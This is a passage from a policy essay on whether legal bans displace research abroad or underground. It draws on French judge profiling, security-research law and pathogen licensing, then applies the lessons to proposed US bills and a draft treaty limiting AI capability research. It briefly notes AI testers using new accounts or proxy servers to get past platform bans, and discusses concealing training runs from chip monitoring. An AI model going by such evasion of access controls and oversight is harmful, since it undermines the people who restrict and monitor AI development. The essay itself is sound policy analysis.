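A foreign scholar could therefore probably publish such a study and avoid prison by staying out of France, but no such study is known. Nor does any foreign company appear to sell profiles of French judges, although American firms sell profiles of American judges and British start-ups have been selling litigation analytics. The data are available abroad, as prices were to the economist who estimated Argentina's inflation from Massachusetts. According to the Ministère de la Justice report, the Cour de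 cassation's free database, which anyone in the world can download in bulk, held nearly 1.3 million rulings. So access to data is not enough to move research abroad, because somebody outside the country also has to want to do the work.

### Why DNA tests went abroad and judge profiles did not

France has another ban on analysis, which many people evade. French law allows genetic testing only for purposes such as medical care, scientific research and court cases. Anyone who orders a test out of curiosity about their ancestry risks a fine of 3,750 euros. Companies in the United States and Israel sell these tests online, and customers post a saliva sample and read the results on a website. Estimates in the French debate usually range from 100,000 to 200,000 buyers a year, and customers are almost never prosecuted.

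The ancestry business is a clear case of relocation, but only the analysis moves. The customer stays in France, and the laboratory was already abroad. Five differences help explain why the ban on profiling judges has not had the same result.

| | Ancestry tests | Profiles of named judges |
|---|---|---|
| Who breaks the law in France | Many private customers | A few companies, law firms or scholars |
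| What the authorities could see | An envelope in the post | A product on sale or a published study |
| Maximum penalty | 3,750 euros | Five years in prison and 300,000 euros, or 1.5 million euros for a company |
| Supply from abroad | Large firms that already serve many countries | No known seller |
| Legal alternative at home | Almost none for someone curious about ancestry | Statistics by court or chamber |

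The expected cost of breaking the two laws is very different. If one buyer in a thousand had to pay the full fine, which is surely more than the real rate, a test would cost an extra 3.75 euros on average. A company selling judge profiles with a one-in-ten chance of the maximum fine would expect to lose 150,000 euros, and its directors might also go to prison. The gap comes as much from the chance of being caught as from the size of the penalty, as the research on deterrence would predict. A company is easier to catch because it has to advertise its product, which would give prosecutors evidence.

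Foreign supply may matter even more. A laboratory in Texas can test French saliva with the machines it uses for everyone else's, so each French customer costs it almost nothing extra. Profiling French judges requires people who can read French rulings and understand French procedure, and nearly all the buyers would be lawyers in France, whom the law can reach. Most rulings come from panels whose members a litigant can't predict, so the market would be small even without the ban, and some of the apparent obedience may be lack of interest.

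The comparison with ancestry testing also makes the profiling ban look better obeyed, because people who buy ancestry tests are easier to count. Foreign testing companies know how many kits they sell and have reasons to publicise the number, while a law firm that profiled judges would keep quiet. The French mostly obey the ban on selling or publishing profiles, but nobody knows how well they obey the ban on making them.

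The French state can also limit judge profiles in a way it can't limit ancestry tests, because it publishes the rulings and could remove the names first. The 2025 working group recommended this almost unanimously for judges, clerks and lawyers, while keeping the criminal offence. Publishers and researchers could apply for a licence to use fuller versions. Parliament has so far been reluctant. In June 2026 deputies adopted the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement N° 26* (2026), which struck out an article of a criminal justice bill that would have hidden the names of judges, prosecutors and clerks in all online rulings. Even if a later law removes the names, anyone who has already downloaded the database will still have them.

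## Research allowed by permission, exemption or licence

When researchers complain about a law that makes analysis a crime, legislators often settle on something like the licences the French working group proposed. They keep the ban but let some people continue with authorisation, which can come from a product's owner, an official exemption, a lenient prosecutor, a defence in the statute or a licence. Each of these can keep research in the country, but they differ in how many people qualify and whether those people can publish their findings.

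### Asking the owner

According to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, an owner's consent can remove most risks under fraud law and the CFAA. Few researchers seem to ask for it, though. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues ran an experiment to find out what happens to those who do.

The experimenters recruited two well-known academics and two established independent researchers, one American and one European. They divided 75 companies that sell consumer electronics or software in the United States among the four, mostly at random. Each researcher emailed the assigned companies, asking to include one popular product from each in their security tests. All but the American independent followed up unanswered emails with a letter to the company's lawyers.

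| | Academics | Independent researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Companies asked | 38 | 37 |
| Companies that replied | 30 | 6 |
| Companies that agreed | 13 | 2 |
| Agreed, as a share of all companies asked | 34% | 5% |
| Agreed, after exclusions | 13 of 33 (39%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues tested the last row and found a significant difference (p = 0.028). They made the gap look smaller by excluding 16 companies that might never have seen the request, all of them assigned to independents, and six whose correspondence they broke off. The gap comes mostly from companies not replying. Among those that did reply, 43% agreed to an academic's request and 33% to an independent's, but most companies ignored the independents.

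With two people in each group, the experiment can't separate the effect of a university address from that of these particular professors' reputations. A larger share of the academics' companies also happened to have a published policy on vulnerability reports (15 of 33, against 3 of 20), and such companies seemed readier to agree. The experimenters refused all phone calls to keep the exchanges uniform, and six of the nine companies that had asked for one then stopped answering. A real researcher would have taken the calls and might have got permission from a few more companies, though a beginner with no publications would probably have got it from fewer.

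Only two of the 15 companies that agreed set no conditions. Twelve wanted advance warning of the findings, four wanted editorial control over the report, and two required a non-disclosure agreement. So at most 11 of the 75 companies, or 15%, left the final decision to publish with the researcher. One approval took eight months. A researcher who accepts a non-disclosure agreement can work legally in their own country but still have to keep the result secret.

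Asking for permission also carries risks. Two academics and an independent researcher agreed to take part in the experiment and then withdrew. Two of them feared retaliation from companies they dealt with regularly and that paid for some of their projects. A researcher who is refused may also be worse off than one who never asked. Park and Albert note that some courts have treated a cease-and-desist letter, together with contract terms, as a sign that access was unauthorised, and a written refusal might count against the researcher in the same way.

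Many companies now publish standing invitations to report flaws, some with cash rewards, so researchers don't have to ask for permission. But a company can still sue someone who accepts unless it also promises not to take legal action. Sometimes the person who gives permission has no right to give it. For example, a friend who lends you an alarm system may only be renting it, and courts have not settled whose consent counts.

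### An exemption that expires every three years

Section 1201, the American ban on breaking digital locks, allows exemptions. Every three years the Copyright Office takes proposals and objections from the public and recommends which exemptions to grant, and the Librarian of Congress decides. Exemptions lapse after three years unless the Librarian renews them, and they never cover supplying tools for breaking the locks.

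Security researchers had only narrow exemptions, such as the one for copy-protected CDs, until they won a more general one in 2015. *Thawing Out the Chilling Effect Of DMCA Section 1201* (2021), by Rapid7, a security company that lobbied for the changes, describes how officials extended it in 2018 to many more kinds of device and accepted that researchers should not answer for what other people do with their results. Until 2021, researchers lost the protection if they broke any other law, in any country. Rapid7's examples of such laws are an electrical code and China's rules on disclosing vulnerabilities. On a strict reading, someone who broke the Chinese rules could have become liable in the United States for breaking a digital lock. The Justice Department backed Rapid7's proposal to remove the condition, and the Copyright Office adopted it.

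The researcher must now have acquired the device lawfully or have authorisation from the owner or operator of the system, but does not need the manufacturer's permission. The work must be solely for good-faith research, in an environment designed to avoid harm, and its results must be used mainly to make such products or their users safer.

Park and Albert use a home alarm to show the limits of the exemption. A researcher who only watches the messages between the window sensors and the control box, and works out how they communicate, does not violate section 1201. If she then reprograms a sensor so that it always reports a closed window, she may be circumventing a technical protection, but the exemption covers her. If she probes the alarm company's servers, she may be liable under the CFAA, which the exemption doesn't affect. If she gives other people a program that reprograms the sensors,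 she may be supplying a circumvention tool. The exemption therefore helps people who study a device they have bought much more than it helps people who study online services or write tools.

Toolmakers' legal position is still unclear. Apple sued Corellium, a company that sells software imitating the iPhone's operating system, partly for supplying circumvention tools. That claim got a long way through the courts, but the companies settled before a judge decided it. The statute's permanent exemptions cover some tools, but Park and Albert report that nobody has ever successfully used these exemptions as a defence.

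In the 2024 round, researchers who test AI systems asked for an exemption because platforms often ban them, and they then need new accounts or proxy servers to continue. HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for reporting flaws, joined the campaign and describes it in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*. The Librarian did not grant the exemption. According to Security Magazine, however, the Copyright Office stated in its recommendation that some common techniques do not violate section 1201. A researcher's lawyer can cite that statement, though a court could still disagree with it.

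There is no count of projects that the exemption made possible. Pisaniello and colleagues report that it did not always reassure the researchers Park and Thomas interviewed. Part of the reason may be that it expires unless renewed. Officials have widened or renewed it in every round since 2015, but a doctoral student who started in 2025 will need one more renewal, in 2027, before finishing. Courts have also never interpreted "good-faith security research", so university lawyers have only the wording to rely on.

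### What American courts and prosecutors changed

The Supreme Court's 2021 Van Buren ruling has none of these weaknesses. Under it, people who misuse valid access to a computer generally do not break the CFAA. The ruling binds every American court, doesn't expire, and requires no qualification. A researcher who opens an ordinary account on a social network to study which advertisements it shows may still breach the terms of service, and the network could sue her for that, but the breach alone should no longer make her a criminal under the CFAA.

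The ruling does little for people who never had access. Courts have since treated websites that are meant for the public and need no account as open to everyone. But Park and Albert point to cases in which access still created liability, even though anyone with the document's long, random-looking address could open it or the server's owner had set it up wrongly. In the United States, the electricity customer who changes one digit in a web address and sees a stranger's bill could argue that this was lawful, but might lose. This uncertainty is a problem for security researchers, because badly configured servers are among the things they most need to find.

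In 2022 the Justice Department went further for this group and advised federal prosecutors not to charge people whose only offence was good-faith security research done in a way that avoids harm. It borrowed the definition of such research from the section 1201 exemption and warned that calling something research would not protect people acting in bad faith. The policy does not bind judges, and a later attorney general could withdraw it. State prosecutors can still use their own computer-crime laws, and companies can still sue under the CFAA. It is hard to tell whether the policy has changed much, because the department brought few CFAA cases before then.

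Pisaniello and colleagues write that even where legal risks have fallen, researchers doubt the improvement will last, since much of it rests on informal decisions or non-binding guidance. British researchers get even weaker assurances. One told a police officer about entering a criminal's network during an investigation, and the officer replied that there was no need to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers and industry groups objected that a firm can't get insurance or instruct its staff on that basis (The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*).

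In *Above the Parapets*, the campaigners at disclose.io nevertheless list the American policy as the model for police and prosecutors elsewhere. This is a reasonable request, since an agency can write such a policy in months while a statute takes years. But in the interviews, researchers mentioned contract law more than any other risk, and a prosecutor's promise doesn't stop a company from suing.

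### Defences planned in Britain and Germany

A statutory defence would address the complaint about informal promises, because only a legislature could take it away. In December 2025 the British security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised such a defence for researchers who "meet certain safeguards". In May 2026 the government announced changes to the Computer Misuse Act. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the package would also give the police a new power, the Cyber Crime Risk Order.

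People briefed on the plans told The Record that the defence would cover only scanning of systems connected to the internet. The researcher would have to be a British national accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council, and would have to do the scanning personally, so senior staff could not direct juniors to do it. Government officials say about 300 people have the accreditation, or 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 who work in the sector. Academics, hobbyists and people who hunt flaws for rewards would mostly be left out. The plans did not address scans by AI agents, which security firms increasingly use.

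Accredited researchers would also have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw. They could not confirm it or find out how serious it was, though owners usually want proof before they act on a report. German judges expected the Modern Solution programmer to stop at the same point.

The plan would do little to bring work back to Britain. Foreign services such as Shodan and Censys already scan the whole internet continuously, and British customers can use their results. Industry bodies say that some British firms already send sensitive research through countries with clearer laws, but that work tends to involve entering attackers' machines, which would remain a crime. Officials worry that a broad defence would give real criminals an excuse. British firms reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws and have reported no trouble convicting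 anyone, though German researchers would probably disagree that their country's law is less restrictive.

In May the Home Office was still refining the proposal. In July two police chiefs were still pressing for the new orders (Poireault, 2026, *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*).

A 2024 draft from Germany's justice ministry made the researcher's purpose decisive instead of their credentials. The University of Bonn's *Die Reform des 'Hackerparagraphen'* sets out three conditions under which getting into protected data would no longer count as unauthorised. The person must intend to find a security flaw, do no more than finding it requires, and intend to report it to the system's operator, the manufacturer or the BSI, the federal office for information security. Hobbyists would qualify on the same terms as professors. The draft left the hacking-tool offence,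 section 202c, unchanged, on the reasoning that someone who prepares a legal test is not preparing a crime.

The difficulty is proving a researcher's intent. The ministry thought that merely claiming a good purpose should not be enough, but that objective evidence should not be required either. Lilith Wittmann, a security researcher who has faced proceedings, objected that intent might not be settled until a case reached court, after the researcher had already borne the costs and worry. Kipker, a law professor, called the draft a good compromise in *The new cybercriminal law* and said it would put researchers in a much better position. He advised them to document their intentions as they work, but recognised that people often find flaws without planning to.

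The Modern Solution programmer, for example, had not set out to find a security hole, and the company disputed his motives. Under the German draft, his case would have depended on which account of his purpose the judge believed. The draft would protect far more people than the British defence, but with less certainty, because a British researcher with the right accreditation would know beforehand whether the defence applied to them.

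The government that wrote the draft collapsed in November 2024, before parliament had passed it. The next government aims to provide legal certainty for security research, but Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026), in *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, were still urging it to act in August, after holding three workshops on what a reform should contain. They report that volunteers who fear prosecution take their findings to the BSI or the Chaos Computer Club, which pass them on to the companies. Organisations run by volunteers struggle to handle the number of reports that arrive this way. This informal kind of authorisation warns the company without exposing the finder, but it works only while the intermediaries can keep up.

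### Licences for dangerous pathogens

A licence is the strictest kind of authorisation, because research without one is a crime whatever the researcher's purpose. The best-studied example comes from biology. After someone posted anthrax spores to American newsrooms and senators in the autumn of 2001, Congress passed two laws on "select agents", a government list of dangerous organisms and toxins such as the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred certain groups from possessing them, including people with serious criminal records and most citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 required laboratories to register with the government and their staff to pass a security check. Unregistered possession is punishable by up to five years in prison, and possession by someone in a barred group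 by up to ten.

Many microbiologists expected the rules to drive people out of the field. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, PNAS, 2010) tested this by analysing papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002. It used papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that is not on the list, as a comparison.

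By most measures, research on both anthrax and Ebola grew after 2002, with more papers a year, more authors, more newcomers and more organisations working together. Dias and colleagues had expected a few registered laboratories to become gatekeepers for everyone else, but that didn't happen. American scientists wrote more papers with foreign colleagues on Ebola, but fewer on anthrax research that didn't involve live, virulent bacteria. The legal burden should have been lightest on that anthrax research, so the rules may have deterred collaboration they barely restricted. American teams also dropped some foreign partners and worked more closely with others.

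Two results were worse. Authors stopped publishing on anthrax and Ebola at a faster rate than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*. The research also became roughly two to five times as expensive, measured by papers per million dollars of federal grants.

The number of papers can grow even as research becomes less efficient, because the government put far more money into defence against biological weapons after the attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field once produced 100 papers a year from $10 million, and that its funding then rises to $60 million while the cost of a paper triples. The field now publishes 200 papers a year, but at the old cost it would have published 600. Counting only papers would therefore miss the harm done by licensing.

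Not all of the extra cost is due to the licences. A sudden increase in funding usually buys less research per dollar, since laboratories have to be built and grants produce papers only years later. *Klebsiella* researchers had no such increase, so comparing the fields can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the money. Either could also explain the faster turnover, since scientists may have given up because of the paperwork, or newcomers may have come for the grants and left when they had spent them.

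Dias and colleagues did not follow people who moved abroad, and scientists who published on Ebola from other countries may never have wanted to work in the United States. But a licensed biologist could publish openly and, unlike most of the security researchers in Park and Thomas's interviews, knew before starting an experiment that it was legal. She also had little choice but to get a licence. A programmer can study a flaw alone on a laptop, whereas Ebola research requires a sealed laboratory, trained staff and samples from someone who already has the virus, all of which an inspector can find.

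## What the record predicts for bans on AI capability research

Inspectors can find an Ebola laboratory, and they could also find the buildings where companies train the largest AI models, which hold tens of thousands of specialised chips. Other AI capability research is more like a programmer studying a flaw on a laptop. Two people may test a new training method on a few chips and describe it in a few pages. Most of the laws in the earlier sections restricted work that needs little equipment, so they are a better guide to how a ban would affect research on new methods than to how it would affect the training of large models.

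### What legislators have proposed

According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) at the start of December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to limiting capability research itself. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into development, and to keep "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The sponsors describe the penalties as civil in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office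 of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Most of the measures would start only after 18 months.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a licensing law that would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the company could keep training stronger models while it waited.

The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, set a prison term of up to ten years for anyone who willfully broke an emergency order or willfully directed, induced or procured a violation. The commerce secretary could issue such an order "suspending or restricting a frontier developer's development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would lapse after 45 days, or 90 for a final order, unless the secretary made a new finding. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the same office,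 the risk must be of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three.

The Sanders-Casar bill would make developing AI "superintelligence" itself punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs* compares the sentence to the one for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that a new Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would police the industry.

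Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025 instead targeted Americans "advancing artificial intelligence capabilities within the People's Republic of China", in the words of its title. It would ban trade in AI technology with China, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison, the maximum under the export laws. Americans who did AI research in China, or with certain Chinese bodies, would face fines of up to $1 million, and companies up to $100 million.

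In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence to be disastrous, published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al.) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, supervise those above 10^22 and move large groups of AI chips into monitored buildings. It would also prohibit research that "advances toward artificial superintelligence or endangers the agreement's verifiability". Each government would have to write this prohibition into its own law.

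| Proposal | What it would restrict | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar bill (2026) | Developing superintelligence; advanced AI work until rules exist | Criminal: up to 20 years |
| Hawley bill (2025) | AI trade and research with China | Criminal for trade, civil for research |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Work that an emergency order suspends | Civil, and up to 10 years for wilful defiance |
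| SAFE AI Act draft (2026) | Speed of capability growth; release of unsafe models | Civil |
| MONITOR Act (2026) | Release without approval | Licensing |
| MIRI draft treaty (2025) | Large training runs and some research | Left to each country |

Some milder proposals would mainly give officials information or the power to have models shut down. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how much AI research AI systems do on their own. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models.

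### What the displacement argument needs

The argument that a ban would only move the work abroad or underground assumes that researchers would notice the legal risk and would not simply stop. They would then have to either find a country that will take them and work about as well there as they did at home, or stay and avoid detection. Some work could survive if only one of these routes were open, but nearly all of it would have to survive for the ban to "only move" the work.

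It would take a lot for most of the banned research to survive, because the losses multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the banned work is done by people who would rather carry on than stop. A third of them move abroad and get 60% as much done there, and a tenth continue in secret at home and get 30% as much done. The surviving share is half of (1/3 × 60% + 1/10 × 30%), or 11.5%. For most of the work to survive, the figures would have to be much higher at every step.

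### What each kind of research needs

The table below estimates what training runs of three sizes require. It assumes that each Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, uses 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling, and rents for $2 an hour. Newer chips would need less power and time for the same run.

| Training run (operations) | Chips running for 100 days | Power | Rent |
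|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26, the FRONTIER Act's threshold | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | $140 million |
| 10^24, the draft treaty's limit | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | $1.4 million |
| 10^22, where the treaty's supervision begins | 3 | 4 kilowatts | $14,000 |

Forty megawatts would supply about 30,000 American homes. The biggest companies were well past that size by 2025. That year, the research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 had cost about $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The top tier of the July FRONTIER Act covers only developers with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in 36 months.

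Algorithmic research, which looks for better ways to train and run models, can require far less computing power. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Peter Barnett of MIRI, lists 36 innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much computing power each took to develop. It finds that about half could still have been developed under a limit of eight H100 chips.

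Barnett's list leaves out methods that companies keep secret, which may need more computing power. The computing power needed for the more demanding innovations on the list had also been doubling every year. Epoch AI estimated that most of what OpenAI spent on computing for research in 2024 went on experiments, not on the final training of the models it released. A researcher can have an idea and run a small test almost anywhere, but finding out whether it works in a very large model takes a very large computer.

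### Whether researchers would notice, and whether they would stop

A company training a frontier model would almost certainly know about a ban. There are few such companies, all have legal departments, and the July FRONTIER Act would require the government to serve its order on the company by name. Such an order should therefore cause little of the confusion that surrounded Germany's hacking-tool offence.

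Algorithmic researchers would have a harder time. Reason reads the Sanders-Casar bill as making it illegal to develop or possess a system that could greatly accelerate AI research. An engineer who halves the memory that language models need, to cut her employer's costs, also makes AI research cheaper, and she may not know whether the ban covers her. Legal fears led about a quarter of the security researchers in the 2017 survey to drop or change a project. A vaguely worded AI ban would probably have a similar effect, with some researchers dropping or changing projects while others continued. Researchers whose universities or employers have cautious lawyers would stop first.

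Large training runs would probably stop first. A board of directors decides whether to go ahead with them, and a company with American customers, investors and data centres has too much to lose by openly defying the law. French legal-data companies were in a similar position and stopped profiling judges, though they also had commercial reasons to do so.

An AI company would also have a profitable legal alternative, because the chips that train a model can serve customers instead. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes several proposals based on this. The simplest is a temporary pause, which could, for instance, require companies to use all their computing to run existing models. A looser version would reserve perhaps 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, and companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety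 share so that they could not hide capability work in it. Under these rules, a company would give up its next model but keep earning money from its current one, which would lower the reward for cheating.

Some staff at AI companies may not want to resist a ban. In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Security researchers, by contrast, have mostly campaigned for looser laws on their own work. But someone who signed the letter might still take a job abroad after a ban that binds only Americans, and nobody seems to have asked the signatories whether they would.

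Algorithmic researchers would be slower to give up. Diffie and Landau thought most American cryptographers simply ignored the export law, and a researcher who can test an idea on eight chips could similarly ignore a ban. But she could no longer publish the work under her own name or put it on her CV. Losing those rewards would matter more to an academic who needs papers than to someone who works for pleasure or can sell the result.

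### Whether another country would take the work

In the 1990s an American firm could have its encryption written in Brisbane because the programmers needed only computers that anyone could buy. Training large AI models requires scarce chips, most of them designed by American companies and made by a Taiwanese one. The United States already restricts their export. If it banned the training at home, it could also refuse to license the chips an American company would need to train its next model in Abu Dhabi.

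But researchers can use chips abroad without emigrating. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia, each with a suitcase of 15 hard drives, to train a model on about 300 rented servers full of Nvidia chips. American export controls had made such chips hard to get in China, so the engineers used them in Malaysia instead. Americans could do the same under an American ban unless it covered what they do on foreign machines.

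The July FRONTIER Act would close some of these gaps. An order would bind a company's affiliates and anyone who knowingly worked with them on the forbidden project. It would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. A lab could not avoid the order by moving the work to its London office, but an unrelated Chinese lab could continue the same research.

Algorithmic researchers could leave more easily. Foreign universities and companies would be glad to hire them, and several American AI companies already have research offices in London, Paris or Toronto. After the China Initiative, departures of scientists of Chinese descent rose by 75%, but most stayed. The Initiative did not forbid their research, though, so a ban would give researchers a stronger reason to leave.

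A government can, to some extent, restrict what its citizens do abroad. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred Americans from supporting the production of advanced chips in China without a licence. The Dutch machine maker ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers, and Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, took its American engineers off development work. The firms did this themselves to avoid trouble with Washington. Hawley's research ban would probably have a similar effect on Americans abroad who plan to return home or keep their passports.

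### Whether the work would go as well elsewhere

Foreign labs evidently don't need to match American spending to produce strong models. The usual example is DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. It reported in December 2024 that the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 had used 2,048 chips of a weaker type made for the Chinese market and cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments. The model was close to the best American ones of the time.

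Lifland and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about an American limit. They argue that it would slow China as well, because Chinese companies improve their models partly by distilling American ones, which means training on the stronger models' answers. Under a limit, those companies would have less capable models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. If this is right, a unilateral ban would reduce the world's capability research by more than the American share. But Lifland and colleagues don't estimate the size of the effect, and they are arguing for a policy they favour. Chinese labs would also still have everything American researchers have already published.

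Emigrants could cancel out some of the gain. Yuki Chen alone wrote a quarter of all Chinese vulnerability reports to Microsoft over three years, and AI research may depend just as heavily on a few people. If 50 people who knew how a leading company trains its models joined foreign labs, migration statistics would barely change, but those labs could skip years of expensive trial and error. Although Hawley's bill targets this transfer, it would do nothing if the 50 went to France, and little if they went to China without intending to return.

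### Whether secret work would stay secret

A training run of 10^26 operations is hard to hide mainly because of the electricity and chips it needs. It draws 40 megawatts, which requires a substantial grid connection and gives off heat day and night, and its 29,000 chips leave sales records. A run of 10^24 operations uses about as much power as a large supermarket, so nobody would find it from its electricity use. Inspectors would have to look for the chips or wait for someone to report it.

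Secrets become harder to keep as a project grows. If each person independently has a 1% chance of talking in a given year, a project of ten people has a 90% chance of staying secret for the year, while a project of 300 has a 5% chance. AI agents that take over much of the programming would make secrecy easier, because a project could do the same work with fewer people, although it would need more chips to run the agents.

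Concealed algorithmic research can look like any other programming, even inside a monitored company. Lifland and colleagues suggest limiting the tools instead of the ideas. Companies could automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier, and auditors with inside access would check compliance. This might work for a few big firms, but auditors can't check everyone who rents a server.

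### Italy's ChatGPT block

One of the few measured cases of people getting around a restriction on AI comes from Italy. On 31 March 2023 the country's data-protection authority announced an order against OpenAI over its handling of personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT for users with Italian internet addresses until 28 April. The order was addressed to OpenAI, so it did not forbid Italians from reaching ChatGPT by other means, such as a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country.

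The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the block in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They used the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in Italy and other European countries. To cancel out anything that affected all of Europe, they compared the change in the Italians' output after the announcement with the change in the others' output over the same days. Italian output fell by about half on the first two working days and then recovered.

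To see whether people were evading the block, Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at Google searches for tools that bypass censorship and at use of Tor, an anonymity network. For each measure, they built a "synthetic" Italy, a weighted average of other countries that closely matched the real one before the block. After the block, the real Italy's figures rose significantly above the synthetic ones.

Some people evidently looked for a way around the block within days. The study can't show how many regained access to ChatGPT, because people who searched for a VPN may not have gone on to use the chatbot, and the programmers' output could have recovered because they went back to working as they had before. The early drop in output is also less certain than it sounds. In a later paper with more than 36,000 GitHub users, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more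 during the block, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks.

Italy's block restricted use, not research, and users did not risk prison. Evading it took a few minutes and a few euros, and the model kept running abroad for everyone else. The French market in ancestry tests works the same way. The closest research equivalent would be an American who rents chips in another country to test a small idea, and the Italian case suggests that many people would do that if nobody checked. A VPN would do little to help a company move a 29,000-chip training run.

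### Rivals, smugglers and secret state programmes

The best argument for expecting displacement is that serious rivals already exist abroad, so foreign labs could take the lead even if no researcher emigrated. An American law would stop companies under American jurisdiction but not labs that answer to other governments.

Chip controls have leaked, too. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in the previous year, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 had been H100s in one place, which they were not, they could have done nearly five training runs of 10^26 operations at once. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. According to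 Hashim and colleagues, he said he had been unaware of it.

A state can also hide a very large programme. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons under cover of civilian research. In 1979 an anthrax leak from a military plant killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. If each employee had had a 1% chance per year of talking, the secret would almost certainly have come out within a month, but that calculation ignores the punishment people faced for talking in a police state.

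### What chip tracking and a treaty could do

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, but advocates of an AI agreement can argue that chips are much easier to police than germs. A laboratory can grow a new stock of anthrax from one vial, while only a few factories in the world can make an advanced chip. Governments could register each chip as it leaves the factory.

Officials can also check roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends it a message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds, round trip, is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. If the chip stops answering, officials can't tell whether it has broken or been smuggled abroad. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't tell them what it is computing.

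For that reason the MIRI draft would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored building. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to complete a 10^24-operation training run, so a small hidden cluster could do little on its own. But somebody could link many small clusters over the internet. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a modest language model on up to 112 chips spread over three continents. This is presumably one reason the draft would also ban research that makes the agreement harder to verify.

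An agreement that included China would remove the most obvious destination for research driven abroad, which no unilateral law can do. Such international agreements have a mixed record. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 33 countries promised to control strong encryption, but each interpreted the promise for itself. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the treaty they propose does not yet exist.

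Even a treaty that everybody obeyed on chips would weaken with time if algorithmic research continued. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., Epoch AI, 2024) estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched within the treaty's limit of 10^24 in about four and a half years.

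Progress would surely be slower than that under a treaty, because researchers could no longer test their ideas in large models. Barnett's figures allow a rough guess at how much slower. If a limit of eight chips had prevented half of the innovations he listed, and each had contributed equally, the pace would halve and the treaty's limit would hold for nearly nine years. Nobody has shown that the contributions were equal. A research ban would extend that period only if it deterred people who can work on eight chips in private.

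## What the record predicts for limits on AI evaluation

AI evaluation means testing an AI system to learn what it can do, how it fails and whether it is safe. It takes far less computing power than training, but an evaluator with a laptop is usually easier to police than someone trying out a new training method on eight chips. This is because she usually needs access to a company's model, and the company can cut her off at once. No government seems to have banned evaluation as such. The limits come from laws and contracts meant to stop other things, such as child abuse, hacking and the spread of nuclear weapons.

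### How a test can break the law

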